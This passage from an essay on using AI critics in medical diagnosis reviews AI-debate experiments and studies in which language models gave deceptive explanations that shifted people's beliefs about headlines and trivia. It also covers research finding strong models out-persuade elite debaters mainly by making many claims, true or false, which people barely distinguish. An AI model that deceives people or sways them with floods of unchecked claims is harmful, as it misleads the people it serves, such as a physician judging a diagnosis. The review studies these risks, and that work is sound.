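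In an earlier experiment in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people short written arguments for a right and a wrong answer to hard reading questions, but the arguments didn't make them more accurate. Adding one round of rebuttals didn't help either. The later experiments allowed longer arguments and let judges ask questions about them or check that quotations were real, but they also differed from the earlier ones in other ways.

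Khan's team found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Michael's team found that with more skilled arguers, judges did better in debates but worse with a lone consultant. Persuasive skill apparently helps judges reach the truth when someone equally skilled argues the other side, and misleads them otherwise. A single critic that tells the physician she is wrong is in the consultant's position, so its false criticisms may mislead her more as it becomes more persuasive.

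Debate still has limits as an aid to diagnosis. In these experiments, one of the two answers was always right. If the man has a clot and the debate is over whether he has pneumonia or heart failure, the physician will still pick one of them, as in the exercise experiment. The judges could also rely on quotations from a fixed text, but no such text can show whether an old man's ankles are swollen because of his heart or his pills. Buçinca and colleagues suggest a variant in which one agent defends the answer a person is likely to give and the other defends the AI's. Unlike a critiquing system, this would at least give the physician's own diagnosis an advocate.

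### Deceptive explanations

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing false and true criticism side by side. In the study, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then told them whether each headline was true, and they could revise their rating. On average, the AI was deceptive half the time, calling true headlines false or false ones true. Some people saw only this verdict, while others also saw an explanation. The researchers generated the explanations by having GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because...".

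The fullest figures are in an earlier version, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, which also had people rate trivia. For the headlines, the effects on the five-point scale were as follows:

| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
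| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Most of the harm to people's judgement came from the false verdict itself, and adding a reason increased it. People were also more easily talked out of a true belief than into a false one, so a physician with the right diagnosis may be at particular risk of abandoning it when a machine wrongly disagrees.

Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The deceptive explanations were not necessarily better arguments. If most people began with roughly the right opinion, an honest explanation could only strengthen it, while a deceptive one could move them across most of the scale. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance. A safer conclusion is that deceptive explanations readily convinced people, with no sign in the results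 that people discounted them.

Several things that should have protected people from deceptive explanations did not. People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly less affected. Those who said they knew more about a headline's subject believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation. Because they rated their own knowledge, this may reflect overconfidence rather than expertise, but overconfident people are among those who most need a machine critic.

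Bad logic did help people to resist: for false headlines, explanations that wouldn't have supported the verdict even if everything in them were true were 0.35 points less convincing. For true headlines the difference was similar but not significant. So the physician might well reject the criticism that the man can't have heart failure because he bought cough medicine, since the conclusion doesn't follow. She would be more vulnerable to the criticism that his NT-proBNP is unchanged when it has in fact tripled, because the logic is valid and only the laboratory's reports show that the premise is false.

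One example in the 2024 version shows how hard it is to sort criticism into true and false. It labels "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange so that searchers can see it after a crash. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the supposedly deceptive explanation is correct. The example comes from the trivia items rather than the headlines and may be an isolated slip, but the researchers had checked the explanations themselves.

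### More claims, true or not

GPT-3 was a weak arguer by current standards. Hackenburg and colleagues tested much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people who argue professionally or competitively. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a person who tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI was still more persuasive. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

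The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, and the researchers slowed down a version of it and shortened its messages.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
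| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

When restricted to human speed and length, the AI was no more persuasive than a coached debater. The restriction mainly reduced the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation, from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

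Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of just 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

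These are correlations. The researchers didn't randomly assign true and false claims, so persuaders who made more false claims may have differed in other ways. The topics were policies, on which people can reasonably disagree, so a change of opinion was neither a mistake nor a correction. The participants also had no particular reason to check the claims, whereas the physician can open a laboratory report and is accountable for what happens to the man. But the finding agrees with Danry's, although it comes from a different task and from models several generations newer.

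The AI's persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again after 5 to 10 months. This is somewhat reassuring about political opinions, but fading over months doesn't help a patient whose physician changes the diagnosis and, within minutes, the treatment.

If much of a machine's power to persuade comes from the amount of text it produces, a critic that produces a page of objections will be hard to resist, whether it is right or wrong, and hard to check. A critic that is limited to one objection and has to show where the evidence for it is will have less of that power. The physician could read "his NT-proBNP is the same as at his last clinic visit" and check it against both reports before the machine added anything else.
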